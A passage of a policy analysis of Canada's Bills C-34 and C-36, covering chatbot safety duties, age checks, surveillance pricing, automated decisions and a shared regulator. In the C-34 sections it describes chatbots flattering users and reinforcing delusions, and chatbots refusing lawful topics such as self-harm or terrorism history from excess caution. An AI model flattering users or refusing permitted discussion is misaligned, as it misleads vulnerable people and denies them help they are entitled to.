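| Breach of the act, a regulation or an order | Administrative monetary penalty | $10 million or 3% of revenue |
| Defying an order or undertaking, obstruction, false statements | Summary conviction | $15 million or 4% of revenue |
| Defying an order or undertaking, obstruction, false statements | Indictment | $20 million or 5% of revenue |

For a group with revenue of $20 billion, the highest administrative penalty would be $600 million. Each day that a violation continued would count as a separate violation. The Commission would have to consider the operator's ability to pay and set the amount to promote compliance, not to punish.

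A company that failed to reduce a risk would face only the administrative penalty, but it would commit an offence if it then ignored an order to fix the problem. In either case, it could defend itself by showing due diligence, and nobody could go to prison. The maximum penalties are lower than in C-63, which would have allowed administrative penalties of up to 6% of revenue and fines of up to 8%.

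### Age checks and privacy

To keep out people under 16, a platform has to find out which users are 16 or older. Geist told the heritage committee on 1 December that tens of millions of Canadians might have to prove their age. A company can ask for identity documents, which thieves may steal, or it can estimate age, usually from a face scan. He said a scan cannot reliably distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old and is less accurate for some racialized groups. The British regulator has said the threshold for a further check would probably have to be above 18, so many young adults would still have to show identification. Many of the firms that do these checks are foreign, and the bill would not require them to keep the data in Canada.

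MediaPolicy.ca expects less disruption for adults because platforms will verify most adults' ages from their search and posting history, and use documents and face scans only for people close to 16. This would be more convenient, but it raises a separate privacy problem because it relies on platforms having already monitored their users closely.

The bill contains safeguards for age checks. The Commission must be satisfied that a check is effective, and that the company uses the information only for the check and destroys it afterward. The Commission must also consult the Privacy Commissioner before it writes guidelines or regulations on age checks, and must give reasons if it rejects the advice. But the cabinet could trigger the ban by naming the platforms, and it does not have to consult the Privacy Commissioner before doing so. Geist is therefore right that the checks could start before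 the privacy review.

It is also unclear whether the ban would work. According to Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC*, OpenMedia's director, Matt Hatfield, told the committee on 17 November that the limits were "performative". In Australia, where a similar ban has been in effect for a year, studies found that 70% to 85% of people under 16 were still on social media. Keeping even 15% of them off might do some good, but the figures make it harder to justify checking everyone else's age. Hatfield also said that the government's own expert panel had never recommended the ban.

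Government MPs have described the proposal differently. In the October debate, Geist reports, the Liberal Kevin Lamoureux called the measure a ban, while his colleague Brendan Hanley described "an earned exemption model" and Michael Coteau told the House that simply banning social media would not work. The exemption is meant to encourage platforms to become safer to win back their younger users. This incentive is reasonable, but the Conservative MP Tamara Kronis pointed out that the bill sets no expiry date for restrictions that the government calls temporary.

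Geist would instead put the safety standards in the act and restrict young people's access only to platforms that fail to meet them. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, suggested a smaller change, delaying the ban until the Commission can assess platforms and grant exemptions. Laidlaw's version would keep the government's incentive and greatly reduce the number of age checks, so Miller may accept it more readily.

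### Companies reading conversations

The bill states that nothing in it requires an operator to search its service proactively for harmful content, although the Commission could still require technology that blocks uploads of child sexual abuse material. For chatbots, this assurance is more limited than it appears. It does not cover a user's statement that she wants to die, because that is not "harmful content" as the bill defines it. And a chatbot can interrupt a conversation about suicide only if software checks every message for signs of it.

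In one sense this changes little, since a chatbot has to process each message to answer it, and OpenAI was already scanning for violent users in 2025. The guidelines on notifying the police would change more, because they might encourage companies to keep more records and have employees read more conversations. People who suspect this may stop confiding in chatbots. That could be good for some of them, but others may have nobody else to talk to.

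The bill exempts private messages on social media from its duties. It has no similar exemption for chatbots, and one would leave little for the duties to cover because almost every chatbot conversation is private. The Commission would have to treat conversations it receives as confidential if the operator had agreed with the user to keep them confidential, but it could disclose them if it found disclosure relevant to a matter before it and in the public interest. It would also have to consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner before issuing its guidelines on notifying police.

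### Free expression

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association objects that platforms could suppress controversial but lawful expression to avoid fines, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. Miller thinks the bill's protections are adequate and says the government considered free expression when drafting it (Karadeglija, 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*). The Department of Justice's Charter Statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression among the constitutional rights the bill engages. Such statements inform the debate and are not legal opinions on whether a bill is constitutional.

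The Conservatives have focused on hate speech. MediaPolicy.ca reports that they want to replace the bill's definition with the stricter criminal standard of "intense and extreme" hate. The government can answer that C-34 would not send anyone to prison, or even require platforms to remove hate speech. Taylor Owen of McGill University asked Conservative MPs whether he had a constitutional right "to receive amplified information". His question applies to the algorithms that choose what to promote, but it does not address the concern that a platform will delete a lawful post rather than risk a fine.

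The same incentive that would lead platforms to remove posts might lead a chatbot to refuse to discuss the history of a terrorist movement, or to end a conversation whenever a user brought up self-harm. The user would find it hard to tell a cautious refusal from a technical limit. OpenMedia complains that the bill merely tells companies they need not restrict users too much, and Schuler writes that the group wants companies to assess how their safety measures affect expression and privacy. For chatbot operators, even the bill's weaker assurance applies only to pornography age checks. Adding it to sections 49 and 53 would take one sentence.

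### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and praise them whether or not they are right. It can be harmless, as when a chatbot praises a mediocre poem, but it is more dangerous when a chatbot reinforces a user's belief that his neighbours are spying on him.

The section 53 list does not mention it. The manipulation rule would cover some cases, because flattery can be a way to build an emotional attachment. But the chatbot in the second example may agree with the user simply because developers train their models on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. Such agreement could still disconnect the user from reality, which is one of the harms the rule is meant to prevent, but it would be difficult to call it a "manipulative engagement technique". The omission is a little strange, because the government itself cites chatbots that reinforce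 harmful behaviour as a reason for the bill.

This may be partly because sycophancy is difficult to define in law. A ban on agreeing with users would be absurd, and distressed people often need supportive language. The Commission could add a more precise rule by regulation, perhaps one about confirming apparent delusions. In the meantime, if sycophancy posed a risk of significant harm, an operator would have to summarise in its safety plan any research it had done on the problem, but an operator that had done none would have no research to report.

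### From the October debate to December

The government tabled its Charter Statement on 19 October, shortly before MPs began three days of second-reading debate. On 23 October, *‘Waiting too long’* (Griffin, 2026) reported that young people were among those asking for a stronger bill. The heritage committee began its hearings in mid-November.

Conservative MPs questioned Miller about censorship when he testified on 1 December, and he told reporters afterwards that he was open to "reasonable" amendments, Karadeglija reported. He also suggested adding video game platforms, according to *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms* (Collins, 2026). In June he had said that the government deliberately left them out because they are not mainly social media and regulating them would intrude on private messages. The bill as written might already let the cabinet regulate some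 games as "online services" that pose a significant risk to children, but their only duties would be to protect children and publish a safety plan.

By 5 December, with amendments due in the new year, two proposals were under discussion in addition to those on games, the hate speech definition and the timing of the age ban. Laidlaw wanted the act to require safety plans to cover addictive features, content recommendation and moderation systems, and interactive safeguards. OpenMedia wanted a more independent Commission, with MPs from all parties vetting the nominees and a parliamentary committee reviewing its most important regulations.

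These proposals are mostly about social media or the regulator. Laidlaw's proposal might help chatbot users if MPs applied it to both kinds of safety plan, because companion apps can also be addictive. None of them would add sycophancy to the list of harmful behaviours, protect lawful conversations from excessive caution, or settle whether a company must call the police.

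## Surveillance pricing in Bill C-36

The government presented Bill C-36, which would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (PPCDA), partly as protection for shoppers. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, told reporters that personal information "should not be used against you for price gouging", according to The Next Web's *Canada wants to stop companies from using your data*. The bill has a general rule on the appropriate use of personal information but does not contain the words "surveillance pricing", so a regulator would have to decide which prices break the rule.

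### Personal prices, dynamic prices and loyalty discounts

Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne told MPs on 23 November that surveillance pricing means using personal information about an individual or group to tailor the price or offer they see (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, 2026). The seller may base the price or offer on a guess about how much they are willing or able to pay.

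Suppose that two customers of an online grocer, Amira and Ben, order the same three items at the same moment. (The figures are invented.)

| Item | Usual price | Amira's price | Ben's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby formula | $45.00 | $49.50 | $42.75 |
| Diapers | $35.00 | $36.75 | $33.25 |
| Coffee | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Total | $100.00 | $106.25 | $96.00 |

Amira's account shows that she buys formula every nine days and never waits for a sale, and her phone's location shows that no other shop near her is open, so the grocer's software infers that she will pay more. Ben came to the site from a price-comparison page and has abandoned two full baskets this month, so the software offers him a lower price. Amira pays $10.25 more than Ben, and neither can see the other's price.

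If formula were scarce and the grocer charged everyone $49.50 for it, that would be dynamic pricing. Amira would be no better off, but the price would depend on the market, not on what the grocer knew about her. *Surveillance pricing could lead to more expensive groceries for some, MPs hear* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported that Renjie Butalid of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute asked MPs to draw a clear line between dynamic and surveillance pricing, also using the example of a parent who urgently needs baby formula.

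Loyalty discounts are harder to classify. A store card that gives every member 5% off uses very little personal data, and anyone can join. Osborne (2026), in *Canada Has a Precedent to Regulate Surveillance Pricing*, distinguishes open discounts based on one fact that the customer volunteers, such as age, from individual prices that a company infers from many pieces of data. The distinction is sensible, but some loyalty programs send each member different offers, which places them in the second category.

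The difference between a surcharge and a discount also depends partly on labelling. The grocer could raise its usual price for the basket to $106.25 and call Ben's price a $10.25 discount, and Amira and Ben would pay what they paid before. A rule that banned individual surcharges but allowed individual discounts would therefore need a way to establish the normal price.

### Evidence that companies do it

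On 30 November, Air Canada, Ticketmaster, Amazon, Walmart and a group representing Canadian retailers told the House ethics committee, which is studying surveillance pricing, that they do not use it (*Air Canada, Amazon, Walmart among companies denying use of surveillance pricing*, BNN Bloomberg and CityNews, 2026).

Lying to a committee would be risky for such large sellers, but their denials cover only what they mean by surveillance pricing. Solomon, for example, defines it as using someone's behaviour, location or inferred characteristics to set prices that are "unfair or inappropriate". A company that set individual prices and thought them fair could truthfully deny surveillance pricing under his definition, but not under Dufresne's.

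Dufresne told the committee that his office had received no complaints about algorithmic pricing. He also said that people may be largely unaware that their data affects the prices they see, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that the practice is rare. His office is funding a project on how video game companies estimate what players will pay for small in-game purchases, and has added a question about personalised pricing to its survey of Canadians.

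Liberal MP Fares Al Soud asked whether customers with religious or medical diets could pay more because their purchases reveal that they have fewer alternatives. Sarah-Louise Ruder of the University of the Fraser Valley answered "absolutely", and said that this had already been observed in the United States. Someone with celiac disease cannot easily switch to ordinary bread, and a long record of gluten-free purchases would reveal this to a pricing system even if the system had no data about the disease.

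Much of the other evidence is American too. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission published early findings from a study of firms that supply pricing tools, which found that the tools could use details as fine as a person's location and browsing history. The study shows what sellers can buy, but not how many of them charge individuals more. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and its partners published a test in which volunteers looked up the same groceries at the same time on Instacart, a delivery service, and saw different prices for many of them. Instacart replied that it had varied the prices at random, without using personal data. The test could not confirm or refute this because it only compared prices.

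Instacart also operates in Canada, so the American results are a reason to check Canadian prices, though they don't measure them. Canada's Competition Bureau published a discussion paper on algorithmic pricing in June 2025, mainly about its effects on competition. Dufresne said that his office, the Bureau and two other regulators had identified the subject as a "potential future area of focus". There seems to be no public estimate of how often Canadians pay a price based on their own data.

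### What section 12 would restrict

The phrase "surveillance pricing" comes from the government's backgrounder on the bill, which lists "unfair uses of personal information such as inappropriate surveillance pricing" among the problems the PPCDA would address (Government of Canada, 2026). The word "inappropriate" implies that some surveillance pricing is appropriate, but the backgrounder does not explain which. Officials told reporters that the bill would prevent unfair outcomes by clarifying the rules on "appropriate purposes", according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*.

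Those rules are in section 12, which Gowling WLG's *From CPPA (Bill C-27) to PPCDA (Bill C-36)* (2026) reproduces beside the earlier versions. Whenever a company gathered, used or shared personal information, both its reasons and its methods would have to be ones that "a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances". The decision must take account of all relevant factors, including these where they apply:

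- how sensitive the information is
- whether the purposes represent legitimate business needs
- how effectively the use of the information meets those needs
- whether less intrusive means would achieve the purposes at comparable cost and with comparable benefits
- whether the person's loss of privacy is proportionate to the benefits, given what the company has done to limit it

These factors do not settle Amira's case. Her grocery purchases are not obviously sensitive, although they suggest there is a baby in her home. The grocer would call higher revenue a legitimate business need. The third factor would favour the grocer if its software were good at finding people who will pay more. Charging everyone the same price would be less intrusive, but the grocer could reply that it would not bring comparable benefits.

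The remaining issue is proportionality, on which the bill is less clear than Solomon suggested. He called it "pretty explicit" that using information breaks the act if the harms outweigh the benefits. But the fifth factor weighs a loss of privacy, and Amira's main complaint is that she lost money. The section also does not specify whose benefits count. If Ben's discount counts, the grocer's case for proportionality gets stronger with each discount it gives.

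The regulator could still consider the higher price, because section 12 requires it to look at "all relevant factors". The CPPA, the privacy act in Bill C-27, listed nearly the same five factors but did not expressly allow others. Osborne points out that fairness and non-discrimination are not on C-36's list. The regulator could consider them under the new wording, but a company would have good grounds to dispute how much weight they deserve.

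### Consent to a personal price

The bill's consent rules may protect Amira more than section 12 does. The grocer would have to record its purposes by the time it collected her data. If it had collected her purchase history only to deliver her groceries, it would generally need her consent to use that history for pricing. Her consent would be valid only if the grocer had explained, in plain language, how it would use the data and any "reasonably foreseeable consequences". Those would surely include higher prices for her, because the system is designed to find people who will pay more.

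The grocer also could not make a sale conditional on her agreeing to uses of her data "beyond what is necessary to provide the product or service". For example, it does not need her location history to sell her coffee. A loyalty program might be different, because the company could argue that personalised offers are the service.

Section 18 lets companies use data without consent for certain business activities, or where they have a legitimate interest that outweighs any foreseeable adverse effect on the person. Both exceptions require that a reasonable person would expect the use, and neither applies if the purpose is to influence the person's "behaviour or decisions". Ben's discount would fail this test because the grocer offers it to persuade him to buy. Amira's surcharge is less clear, since the grocer could claim that it expects her to buy anyway and only wants a higher price. It would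 be odd for the bill to treat the surcharge more leniently than the discount, and the regulator would probably reject that reading.

Section 21 would let the grocer use customers' records for internal research and development without consent if it first removed whatever directly identified the customers, so it could probably train a pricing model this way. It would still need data about Amira to set her price. The bill also defines personal information to include what a company infers about someone, so the grocer's estimate of what Amira will pay would be her personal information too.

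Most shoppers tick consent boxes without reading them, so the grocer might easily get Amira's agreement. Section 12 would still apply, because it covers uses of data "whether or not consent is required". The outcome therefore depends largely on how the regulator interprets that section.

### Does the bill only restate PIPEDA?

The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, or CCLA, argued the day after the bill appeared that many of its supposed benefits "simply re-state" rules that federal privacy law has had since the beginning. Its examples included the ban on "some types of surveillance pricing". The relevant rule in PIPEDA is section 5(3):

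| Point | PIPEDA | Bill C-36 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | Purposes must be ones a reasonable person would consider appropriate | The same, and the manner must be appropriate too |
| Relation to consent | Section 5(3) does not mention it | Applies whether or not the act requires consent |
| Factors | None listed | Five listed, plus any others that are relevant |
| Inferences about a person | Not mentioned in the definition of personal information | Expressly included |

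The basic test is almost word for word the same. The law firm Blaney McMurtry (2026) calls the new version stricter, and the added word "manner" could occasionally matter, for example if a grocer pursued an acceptable purpose, such as offering discounts, by secretly tracking where its customers go. The list of factors is a smaller change than it looks, because courts already ask similar questions when they apply PIPEDA.

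Dufresne's testimony supports the CCLA. He told MPs that PIPEDA already limits companies to appropriate purposes and requires them to get meaningful consent and explain their practices clearly. His office will consult on formal guidance about how the current law applies to personalised pricing, and hopes to issue it within months. The plan to issue guidance suggests that the current law covers the practice at least partly.

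Its reach is uncertain. According to Osborne, the Commissioner's existing guidance rules out profiling that leads to discrimination contrary to human rights law. Other unfair or unethical profiling will "generally be found inappropriate", but the guidance does not define what counts as unfair or unethical. Charging Amira more because of her religion would therefore be a much clearer breach than charging her more because the other shops are closed.

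The CCLA is right that C-36 contains no new ban on surveillance pricing. It also credits the bill with overdue enforcement mechanisms, which are a large change. At present, Dufresne cannot fine a grocer that ignores his view of section 5(3).

### Solomon's "super careful" approach

Solomon said the changes would restrict surveillance pricing but not ban it, according to The Star's *Canada moves to restrict use of personal data for custom prices* (2026). In an interview carried by paNOW's *Ottawa’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026), he explained that it would be easy to ban the use of personal information in pricing, but the government had to be "super careful" not to penalise members of rewards programs.

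This is a fair objection to the broadest proposals, such as Butalid's "general prohibition" on using personal information to set individual prices, which would probably cover personalised discounts as well as surcharges. But Parliament could exempt loyalty programs from a ban, so the objection is not a reason to leave pricing out of the bill. Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute told BetaKit that the bill seemed to imply that only higher individual prices were inappropriate. She wanted that idea "tested against real business models" and called the details "pretty hazy".

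The public may be less cautious than Solomon. The Next Web cites an Abacus Data poll from early March in which 52% of 1,931 Canadians wanted to ban surveillance pricing and another 31% wanted to allow it under stricter rules. However, paNOW reports that the poll's definition of algorithmic pricing included price changes by time of day, so some respondents may have been objecting to dynamic pricing, which C-36 would not affect unless it used personal information.

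Solomon described a process with several steps:

1. Parliament passes the bill.
2. The government sets up the new regulator, which officials expect to take 18 months.
3. The minister directs the regulator to issue guidance on what counts as surveillance pricing and what the act allows.
4. Canadians complain about companies that do not follow the guidance.
5. The regulator investigates and enforces the act.

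He said that a company that did not comply with the guidance would be "in contravention of the act". That is probably too simple, because guidance normally explains how a regulator reads a law. The company would have to have broken section 12 itself, and it could argue that the regulator had misread the section. A regulation would be firmer, and Osborne notes that the cabinet could use regulations to add obligations, but Solomon's plan relies on guidance, at least initially. He called C-36 a "principle-based bill", according to Unpublished's *Carney government hands new privacy provisions to yet-to-be-established digital regulator* (2026).

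The 2028 estimate follows from the second step. If Parliament had passed C-36 by the end of 2026, the 18 months would have ended in mid-2028, and the regulator would then have had to write the guidance. The bill was still waiting for its second-reading debate in mid-September, so even late 2028 now looks optimistic. DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) explains that C-36 also cannot take effect until C-34 does. Parliament Audit's estimate of about 2030 is compatible with this, because 2028 was only the earliest likely date.

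*Unpublished* reports that the government could bring parts of the act into force before the regulator is fully operating. Companies would then have to follow section 12 without official guidance on pricing. Dufresne's guidance under PIPEDA might fill some of the gap, since the two laws' tests are so similar.

A more basic weakness of the fourth step is that Amira cannot complain about a price difference she cannot see. Dufresne thinks people should be warned when companies target them with surveillance pricing, according to Global News' *Canadians should be warned when targeted by surveillance pricing*. C-36 would require companies to disclose automated decision systems only if they could have a "legal or similarly significant effect" on people. An extra $10.25 on a grocery order probably would not qualify.

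### Laws that regulate the price directly

Maryland's House Bill 895, which took effect on 1 October 2026, regulates the price directly. A grocer whose shop is larger than 15,000 square feet may not charge a customer more because of what it knows about that customer, and neither may an outside delivery company. The Next Web describes it as the first state ban in the US. If Amira's grocer were that large and located in Maryland, her surcharge would be illegal without anyone having to weigh her privacy against the grocer's business needs.

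The Maryland law is also much narrower than C-36. It does not cover flights, clothes, video games or small shops, while section 12 would apply to personal information in almost any commercial activity covered by federal privacy law. The Maryland law targets price increases, so a grocer might try to get around it by raising its usual prices and giving most customers individual discounts.

Manitoba's government introduced a similar measure, Bill 49, in March 2026. It would stop retailers from using personal data to raise an individual's price, online or in stores, and is not limited to food. Manitoba has clearer authority over shop prices than the federal government does, which may partly explain why the federal bill regulates the data instead. AIDA's amended list of high-impact systems would have covered AI that set prices for services, but not for groceries. Quebec's privacy law, Law 25,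 restricts profiling and might apply to personalised prices, but Osborne notes that no court has tested this.

New York requires a prominent warning when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. With such a warning, Amira would at least know that she had something to complain about. Osborne objects that disclosure alone will not stop the practice, and customers with no other shop to go to would indeed gain little from a warning.

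Osborne would instead borrow from the federal Telecommunications Act of 1993, which forbids phone and internet carriers from charging rates that are "unjustly discriminatory". The telecommunications regulator has used this power repeatedly. In 2015 it ruled against Bell, a large carrier, after a complaint that Bell in effect charged customers eight times more to reach competitors' content than its own. Osborne wants privacy law to define unfair discrimination to include unjust individual prices, and to let the regulator judge each case. That would add the reference to fairness that section 12 lacks and make the higher price itself relevant. It would give companies little more certainty than C-36 does, because "unjustly" is nearly as open to argument as "inappropriate".

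## Automated decisions, enforcement and the new regulator in Bill C-36

Section 63 of the PPCDA, the privacy act that Bill C-36 would create, regulates companies that use software to make decisions about people. The bill contains no separate AI act. Suppose Amira, the grocery customer, applies to her bank for a car loan and the bank's software recommends a refusal. PIPEDA has no rule on automated decisions, but under C-36 she could demand an explanation and put her case to a person.

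### Which decisions count

An automated decision system is any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", according to the definition reproduced in HR Reporter's *The most significant change to Canada's private sector privacy legislation*. The definition names rules-based systems and regression analysis as well as neural networks and machine learning, so a traditional points scorecard would qualify. Because the definition includes technology that only assists, a bank could not avoid the rules by having a loan officer approve each recommendation.

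The duties apply if the system's prediction, recommendation or decision could have a "legal or similarly significant effect" on the person. The CPPA, the 2022 privacy bill, set the threshold at a "significant impact". Gowling WLG considers the new threshold higher, and Fasken traces its wording to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law.

The new wording looks narrower, because "similarly" compares the effect with a legal one, such as losing a contract or a benefit. If an insurer's software flags a claim for extra checks and the payment arrives six weeks late, the impact is significant for a customer who needs the money for rent. But the customer is still legally entitled to the payment, and the insurer could argue that a delay is not comparable to losing it. A refused loan would probably qualify under either version, so the change should matter mostly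 in borderline cases. Until a regulator or court rules on those cases, companies will decide for themselves whether they have to explain such decisions.

C-36 is broader than the GDPR in one way, because the Canadian definition is not limited to decisions made "solely by automated means". Sookman (2022), criticising the CPPA's automated-decision rules, quoted that phrase from a non-binding passage of the GDPR that calls for safeguards on such decisions.

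### Notice, explanation and human review

Companies would have to disclose that they use these systems, which DLA Piper notes C-27 would also have required. If a general notice is enough, Amira could learn that her bank uses software to assess loans, but her refusal letter might not mention the software.

If she asked for an explanation, the bank would have to tell her what type of personal information the system used, where it came from and which factors mattered most. The bank might answer that the system used credit records from a credit bureau and that her short borrowing history counted heavily against her. This would help her find a mistake in the records. It would be less useful for detecting discrimination, since one applicant's explanation does not show how the software treats other applicants.

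Amira could also make written representations to an employee who is able to review the decision. The CPPA had no equivalent. According to openparliament.ca, one participant at a committee hearing on C-27 pointed out that, unlike Quebec's law, the bill did not let people oppose the use of an automated system or have its decision reviewed. C-36 adds the review but not the right to oppose the system's use, so Amira could not insist that a human make the decision from the start.

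The right to review is also fairly weak. The employee could read the applicant's letter and confirm the refusal. The applicant could then complain to the regulator, but the regulator would consider whether the bank had followed the privacy act, not whether it should have lent her the money.

Job applicants would have these rights only at federally regulated employers. An applicant rejected by the bank's hiring software could ask for an explanation, but an applicant to a retail chain that used the Toronto firm's software could not.

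### What changed from the CPPA

Most of C-36 comes from the CPPA. According to Fasken, several of the differences between the two, including those on inferred information and anonymization, began as amendments that the House industry committee adopted before C-27 died. The committee never reached AIDA.

| Subject | CPPA as introduced in 2022 | Bill C-36 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions that count | "Significant impact" | "Legal or similarly significant effect" |
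| Human review | None | Written representations to an employee who can review the decision |
| Personal information | Information about an identifiable individual | Also includes information inferred about the individual |
| Anonymized information | Nobody can identify the individual by any means | No reasonably foreseeable risk that anyone could |
| Use without consent for a legitimate interest | Collection and use | Collection, use and disclosure, after a privacy impact assessment |
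| Who imposes fines | A new tribunal | The Commission |

### Deletion and deepfakes

PIPEDA already lets people withdraw consent and allows companies to keep data only as long as they need it. The privacy lawyer David Fraser (2026) explains in *Canada's proposed new privacy law* that these rules implied a duty to delete the data. C-36 would make that duty explicit by giving people a right to have their information disposed of. The company could delete or anonymize the information, or refuse on certain grounds, such as some legal restrictions.

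Evan Solomon, the AI minister, presented this as a way for people to have deepfakes deleted. Fraser doubts that it would work in every case, and there are good reasons to agree with him. The act mainly covers commercial activity, so it would not normally apply to a teenager who makes a fake video of a classmate at home. It is more likely to apply to a website that hosts the video, but an anonymous site abroad could ignore the request. People can also use the right only after someone has found the video, and by then others may have copied it.

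Deletion is harder still when a company has used a photograph to train an AI model. Erasing the file does not change the model, and retraining a large model for one person would be very expensive.

### Children's data and the fundamental right to privacy

C-36 defines a child as anyone under 18 and classifies all of a child's personal information as sensitive, along with health, genetic and some biometric data, political opinions and several other categories. Companies would need stronger security for sensitive information. They would also have to consider its sensitivity when deciding how long to keep it and whether they need express consent.

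The bill would also remove one ground for refusing a request to delete a child's information. Under the CPPA, a company could refuse if deletion would affect the accuracy or integrity of its service. Under the bill, a game company could not use that ground to keep a 14-year-old's playing history.

The regulator would have to consider the best interests of children whenever it used its powers. Gowling WLG lists this as one of several mandatory factors, which also include the size of the company, Canada's trade obligations, and the importance of economic growth, competition and innovation. The bill does not rank the factors, so the regulator could give children's interests a lot of weight or only a little.

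The purpose clause would recognise privacy as a "fundamental" right. This would not by itself give Amira grounds to sue, but judges use purpose clauses to interpret unclear provisions, such as the threshold for automated decisions. The CCLA calls this recognition "purely rhetorical", which is probably too harsh. However, the official summary in the House of Commons of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) balances the protection of personal information against organisations' need to use it. A company could rely on that need just as Amira could rely on her right.

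### Using personal data to train AI

An AI developer copying millions of public web pages could not realistically ask everyone named on them for consent. Fasken writes that the bill's broader exceptions to consent address such problems, including the training of AI models on publicly accessible information. But Fraser notes that nothing in the bill expressly permits developers to collect this information for training, and finds that surprising given the government's support for AI.

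The two views are compatible if developers can use the exception for legitimate interests. A developer would first have to carry out a privacy impact assessment and take steps to reduce foreseeable harm to individuals. As with personal prices, a reasonable person would also have to expect the use, and that test may be the hardest to meet. A woman who described her illness on a patients' forum in 2012 probably did not expect a company to train a chatbot on her post. By 2026 many people do expect companies to train on anything they can find, but it would be strange if a practice became lawful because people were resigned to it. The bill does not specify whether to judge expectations when the person posts or when the company trains its model.

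The cabinet could also add AI training to the list of business activities that need no consent, without a vote by MPs. Companies could use de-identified customer records for internal research. They could also anonymize data, which would take it outside the act, and the less absolute definition of anonymization makes this more practical. But the definition still requires companies to alter the data "irreversibly and permanently", which is hard to do with data such as free text, where a few unusual details can identify the writer.

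C-36 would also require a company to do a privacy impact assessment, with measures to reduce the risks, before it sends personal information out of Canada. A Canadian clinic that used a foreign company's AI to summarise patient notes would often have to do one.

### A regulator shared by two bills

Bill C-34 would create the Digital Safety Commission of Canada to oversee social media and chatbots. C-36 would add private-sector privacy to its work, rename it the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada and set its membership at five full-time members. The cabinet would appoint all five.

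The cabinet would designate one member other than the chair as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. This commissioner would take over complaint investigations and audits from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, who would continue to oversee the federal government's use of personal information. The new commissioner and at least one other member would form a Privacy and Consumer Data Division, which would mediate disputes and approve industry codes of practice.

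If Amira's bank refused to explain its decision, her complaint could go through these stages:

1. The new commissioner investigates, with powers to compel testimony and records and to enter business premises. The Division may try to mediate.
2. If the commissioner finds a breach, he or she issues a notice of contravention, which can include a proposed order and a proposed penalty.
3. If the bank does not contest the notice, the law treats the bank as having admitted the breach, and the order and penalty take effect.
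4. If the bank or Amira asks for a review, the Commission can confirm, change or cancel the commissioner's findings.
5. Either side may be able to appeal to the Federal Court.

This should be much faster than the two separate proceedings under PIPEDA.

A dispute over the tribunal stalled C-27 in committee. The government has now dropped the tribunal, but it did not adopt the Conservatives' alternative of letting the Privacy Commissioner impose penalties himself.

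The tribunal's one clear advantage was that it would have separated the investigator from the judge. Under C-36, the commissioner's own colleagues would review the commissioner's notices. If the commissioner and the other member of the Division stood aside, three people would be left to decide. The right to appeal to the Federal Court partly compensates for this, though an appeal would cost a large company a much smaller share of its means than it would cost an individual like Amira.

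### Penalties and lawsuits

The bill has two tiers of penalty, with the same maximums as the CPPA. Each maximum is the greater of the two figures.

| Tier | Examples | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative monetary penalty | Breaking certain provisions of the act | $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue |
| Fine after prosecution on indictment | Knowingly failing to report a data breach, re-identifying de-identified data, defying a Commission order | $25 million or 5% of gross global revenue |

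A company with $4 billion in revenue could face an administrative penalty of up to $120 million, or a fine of up to $200 million after a conviction. The Department of Justice's Charter Statement on C-36, tabled on 19 August, explains that administrative penalties are meant to promote compliance, not to punish, and have no minimum.

Once the regulator or a court had found a breach, anyone affected would also have two years to sue for the resulting loss or injury. Fraser worries that this could overwhelm the provincial courts. He cites the coffee chain Tim Hortons, whose app had about 1.6 million active users in July 2020. Privacy commissioners later found that the app had collected users' locations illegally. Each user could have sued, he argues, even though the company never used the data. But the clause he quotes allows damages only for "loss or injury", so users who had suffered neither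 should recover nothing. Most of the rest would probably join a class action, as did some Tim Hortons customers, who received a settlement worth about $16 million in gift cards.

### Objections to the new regulator

The move away from the Privacy Commissioner has drawn the most criticism. Geist (2026), *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, calls it both the bill's most important development and its biggest mistake. The present commissioner is an officer of Parliament, whose appointment both chambers must approve. The cabinet alone would choose his replacement, and the Commission would report through a minister. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* identifies that minister as Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment to Canada. AIDA drew much the same objection because its enforcer would have worked inside the ministry that promotes the AI industry, whereas the Commission would at least be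 a separate body.

OpenMedia also claims that no comparable democracy merges its privacy and online safety regulators in this way. Britain and Australia, for example, keep them separate.

Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, reacted more warmly to the bill than his defenders did. In a statement quoted by CFJC Today, he noted the transfer but praised the bill overall, especially its stronger enforcement powers, and wrote that he was "pleased to see many of my recommendations reflected". He may prefer better rules under another regulator to weak rules under his own office, although he also has reason to be tactful about losing part of his job. The Conservatives promised to examine the bill carefully and accused the Liberals of repeatedly seizing power to invade people's privacy.

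The second objection is the Commission's workload. Five members would have to run the under-16 social media regime, supervise chatbots and oversee privacy in most of the private sector. Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* found that experts were divided on the plan. There is a reasonable case for a single regulator. Age checks, for instance, raise both safety and privacy questions, and a platform that received contradictory orders from two agencies could use the conflict as an excuse not to comply. The separate commissioner and Division should also keep online safety work from crowding out privacy work, but they would share a chair and a budget with the online safety staff.

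A shared budget matters because online safety is likely to produce more urgent cases. The Commission would be under enormous pressure to act the same day if a chatbot encouraged a teenager to harm herself, but not if a lender gave an inadequate explanation for refusing a loan.

The CCLA's objections are more about the rules. It credits the bill with a transparency measure for automated decisions, but argues that broad business exceptions and permissive rules on de-identified data weaken it. In the Charter Statement, the government replies that the act remains based on consent and balances individuals' privacy against organisations' needs. Fasken adds that strict consent rules work badly for activities such as fraud detection. A bank can't reasonably ask a suspected fraudster for permission to check his transactions. That justifies an exception for fraud, but not necessarily one for any legitimate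 interest a company can describe.

### Seven steps to 2030

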